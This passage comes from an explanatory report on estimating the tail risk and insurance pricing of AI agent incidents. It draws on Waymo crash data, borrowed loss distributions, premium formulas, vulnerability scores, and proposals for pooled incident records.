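The company should then check whether an agent could lose $222 million in one incident. If the payment system requires a person to approve any transfer above $5 million, a loss that large would take many transfers or a different kind of harm, such as a lawsuit. If a limit like this holds, the company can cap the severity curve and get a much lower estimate.

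### The best real example: driverless cars

Of all AI systems, driverless taxis come closest to having the data this procedure needs. Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It compares the number of crashes they have with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

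Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided at each level of severity. We can use these to work out the approximate number of crashes and the rates.

| Severity of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| Airbag deployed | 78 | 435 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
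| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

One crash can appear in more than one row. The reduction is 82% for the first two rows and 95% for the last. The last figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, but allowing for chance in that count alone, the reduction in serious crashes is still between about 85% and 99%.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern, although over far fewer miles. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports on a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles. Claims for property damage were 88% less frequent, and those for bodily injury 92% less frequent. Claims are a closer measure of what an insurer pays than crashes are, but these percentages reflect only the number of claims, not their cost.

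AI incident data could usefully copy two features of Waymo's data. First, Waymo (2025) lists separate public files for crashes and for miles driven in each location, so outsiders can recalculate the crash rates. The crash file also includes the identifiers from the company's reports to the federal road-safety regulator. Second, Waymo tries to apply the same reporting threshold to driverless cars and human drivers when comparing them. Human drivers often don't report scrapes that a driverless car's sensors would record. Waymo (2023) therefore suggested comparing only collisions that human drivers would typically report, and counted two such collisions in its first million driverless miles.

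#### What 270 million miles can't show

Zero crashes in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no serious crashes in the 5.4 million miles it had driven in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

The full record has similar limits for rarer events. If some kind of crash has never happened in 270 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once per 90 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, or over 200 million a year, so a crash of that kind could still happen up to about twice a year.

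The top category also includes both a crash that breaks one person's leg and a crash that kills several people. The data therefore show how often serious crashes happen, but not how heavy the tail is within that category.

A bigger gap is that a fleet can receive the same faulty software on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Hundreds of millions of miles without such a failure are less reassuring than they sound, because the relevant count is the number of software updates, which is far smaller. New conditions could also bring new kinds of crash. The benchmarks Waymo uses are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped.

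### Borrowing a distribution from another field

For most AI systems, nobody has data comparable to Waymo's. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar process until AI data accumulate.

One version of the method starts with the distribution for a system without AI and adds a small chance, ε, of an extreme failure:

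F(x) = (1 − ε) × F_body(x) + ε × F_tail(x)

Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail. In the other version, the analyst assumes that the AI system behaves like the one it replaces, then re-estimates the curve as new data arrive and checks whether it still fits.

Perrier tries the method in two simulations of an invented logistics company that can use AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. The first simulation links the three stages with a copula. The second moves each stage between working, minor failure and major failure, with fixed probabilities. Using AI at every stage lowered the 95% quantile by 29% in the first simulation and raised it by 82% in the second. In both, it worsened the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases.

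That last result largely follows from the assumptions, because Perrier gave the AI systems a small chance of extreme failure. One of these assumptions also seems not to work as intended, since the AI forecaster's supposedly extreme errors average about 3.7 percentage points, while its ordinary errors average about 8. A comparison with real forecasting errors would have revealed this.

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of borrowing. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. At that rate, we would expect about ten serious crashes among Waymo's 185 injury crashes, but there were three. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Borrowing the human rate would have overstated Waymo's risk by a factor of three or more, and it could understate the risk for another system.

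For the invoice company, a borrowed ξ would still be better than one estimated from 20 losses. But the tail estimate would depend largely on which field ξ came from, so the company should try values from several fields.

### Pricing the risk as an insurer would

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for insurance premiums:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

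The first three terms give the expected loss. Tests in realistic conditions would show how often the system fails, which gives the probability, and deliberate attacks by experts would show how severe a failure could get. The system factor rewards good safeguards, the sector factor accounts for riskier industries, and the accumulation factor covers losses that hit many customers at once.

For the invoice company, with 22 large losses a year and ξ = 0.8, the expected loss is about $53 million. If all three factors are 1 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is about $59 million. At ξ = 1.0 the average loss is infinite, so the formula gives no finite premium unless the policy caps the insurer's payout.

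The formula is a sensible way to price ordinary losses, but it puts the whole risk of a shared fault into one multiplier, the accumulation factor. The faulty update adds only $3 million (about 6%) to the company's expected annual loss, but at ξ = 0.6 it triples the 99% quantile. An insurer therefore can't choose the accumulation factor from the average loss and needs a separate model of shared faults. Trout and colleagues recommend building such models and acknowledge that traditional actuarial methods help least here.

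The experience of nuclear insurers is somewhat encouraging. With few accidents to study, they estimated that a serious one would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Their engineers inspected the plants, so their accuracy is evidence that close inspection can partly make up for missing loss data, although AI systems change much faster than reactors.

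### Scoring vulnerabilities

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score between 0 and 1 for each of 29 kinds of AI vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data. They start with ratings from 0 to 5 for likelihood, L, and impact, I, and combine them with a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25)

U makes up 35% of the score. The rest comes from ratings of the social setting, level of regulation, technical exposure, public access and the risk that remains after safeguards.

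The likelihood rating for each kind of incident depends on how common that kind is in the AI Incident Database relative to other kinds. Like the indices built on ranked severities, the rating doesn't account for how much people use the systems or for the total number of incidents.

The other ratings also compress the differences, because they add 0.438 to every score for a general-purpose chatbot. Discriminatory results, the highest-ranked vulnerability, score 0.770, while excessive trust caused by a misleading interface scores 0.438 despite a likelihood rating of zero. A reader can't infer from these scores how much more one vulnerability costs than the other.

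Muhammad and colleagues also simulate each score thousands of times, which they describe as a way to model tail risk. The simulation varies the ratings slightly around their chosen values, so the 90th percentile for discriminatory results is 0.783, close to the median of 0.769. This spread measures how sensitive the score is to its inputs and contains no information about large losses.

CORTEX could help a company decide which vulnerabilities to check first. It can't help test whether legal risk tiers are right, because a system in a higher tier under the EU's AI Act gets a higher regulation rating, and therefore a higher score.

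None of the three proposals appears to have been tested against actual losses. In principle, an insurer could do this simply by applying each method to its customers at the start of a year and comparing the results with that year's claims. The test would show fairly quickly whether a method ranks customers correctly, but it would take much longer to show whether the method estimates the tail accurately.

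### What should an incident record contain?

Trout and colleagues suggest recording the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the organisations involved, the cause and any technical logs. A minimum record for tail estimates could omit some of these fields but would need a few others.

| Field | What an analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event, its discovery and each payment | Allowing for losses that appear late |
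| Type of task and what the system had authority to do | Grouping incidents that could have had the same consequences |
| Model, version and supplier | Finding shared faults |
| An identifier for the underlying fault | Adding up losses with one cause |
| Gross loss and money recovered | Fitting the severity curve |
| Number of people affected, and harms without a price | Counting harm in its own units |
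| Which safeguards failed and which one stopped the incident | Using near misses as precursors |
| How the company found out | Estimating how many incidents are missing |

The last field is easy to record and unusually useful because it helps an analyst estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody found. Suppose customers report 1,000 incidents, automatic monitoring finds 800, and 400 appear on both lists. Customers reported half of the incidents that monitoring found. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total is 2,000. The method fails if the same incidents are easy for both customers and monitoring to find. This is likely for large incidents, so an analyst should apply the method separately to small and large losses.

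Companies would also have to record exposure in a separate file that lists the number of tasks each month for each model version and level of authority. Software can produce this file automatically. Without these counts, a pool of incident records would have the same weakness as today's public databases.

Companies could fill in a full record for each incident above a fixed threshold, such as $10,000, and for any near miss in which the system exceeded its authority. For everything else, monthly counts and total costs would be enough, because a full record for every $10 mistake would waste time. Companies would need to group losses that share a cause before applying the threshold, as banks do.

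### Who would share the records?

No single company is likely to have enough large losses for a tail estimate, so companies or their insurers would have to pool their loss data, as banks do through ORX. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared insurance database and cite precedents such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports. In 2021, major US cyber insurers formed a company to analyse their combined data, after years of not sharing it.

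Confidentiality makes shared faults harder to find. If a pool removes the supplier, version and date from its records to protect its members, nobody can tell that ten losses came from one update. But keeping these details may let competitors work out who had the loss. A trusted administrator could hold the full records, link the related losses and release only the combined event.

Legal exposure is a serious obstacle. Lawyers may advise a company not to write a frank account of what went wrong, because it could help the other side in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information for this reason. Legal protection for shared reports would help. A US law already gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but Congress has repeatedly let it lapse. Any protection should still let injured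 people obtain the underlying evidence, or it would make harm easier to hide.

Companies also have a reason to under-report even when the law protects them. If premiums rise with the number of reported incidents, an honest company pays more than a careless one that doesn't look for them. An insurer could reduce this incentive by rewarding complete records and checking random samples of logs. Companies will miss some incidents unintentionally, because an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

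Existing insurance claims won't supply the missing data by themselves. Leung and colleagues point out that an AI-related loss can fall under cyber, crime, professional liability or several other kinds of policy that don't mention AI. Unless claims handlers mark these claims as AI-related, an insurer may pay for AI failures without knowing how many there were.

AI agents change so quickly that any company can learn only a limited amount from its own past losses. Suppose the invoice company halves the weight of each loss every six months to account for these changes. With 20 recorded large losses a year, it would never have the equivalent of more than about 29 current ones, however long it waited. It would take about 11 such companies to reach the 320 needed to narrow the estimate of ξ to between 0.6 and 1.0. If they all relied on the same model, their losses would overlap, and it would take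 more companies.

A new model version can suddenly change the failure rate, so the company should estimate that rate from recent incidents and tests. The cost of a duplicate payment or a data breach depends more on contracts and courts, which change slowly. Older records can therefore still help estimate severity, as long as the new agents don't have the authority to cause larger losses than the old ones could.
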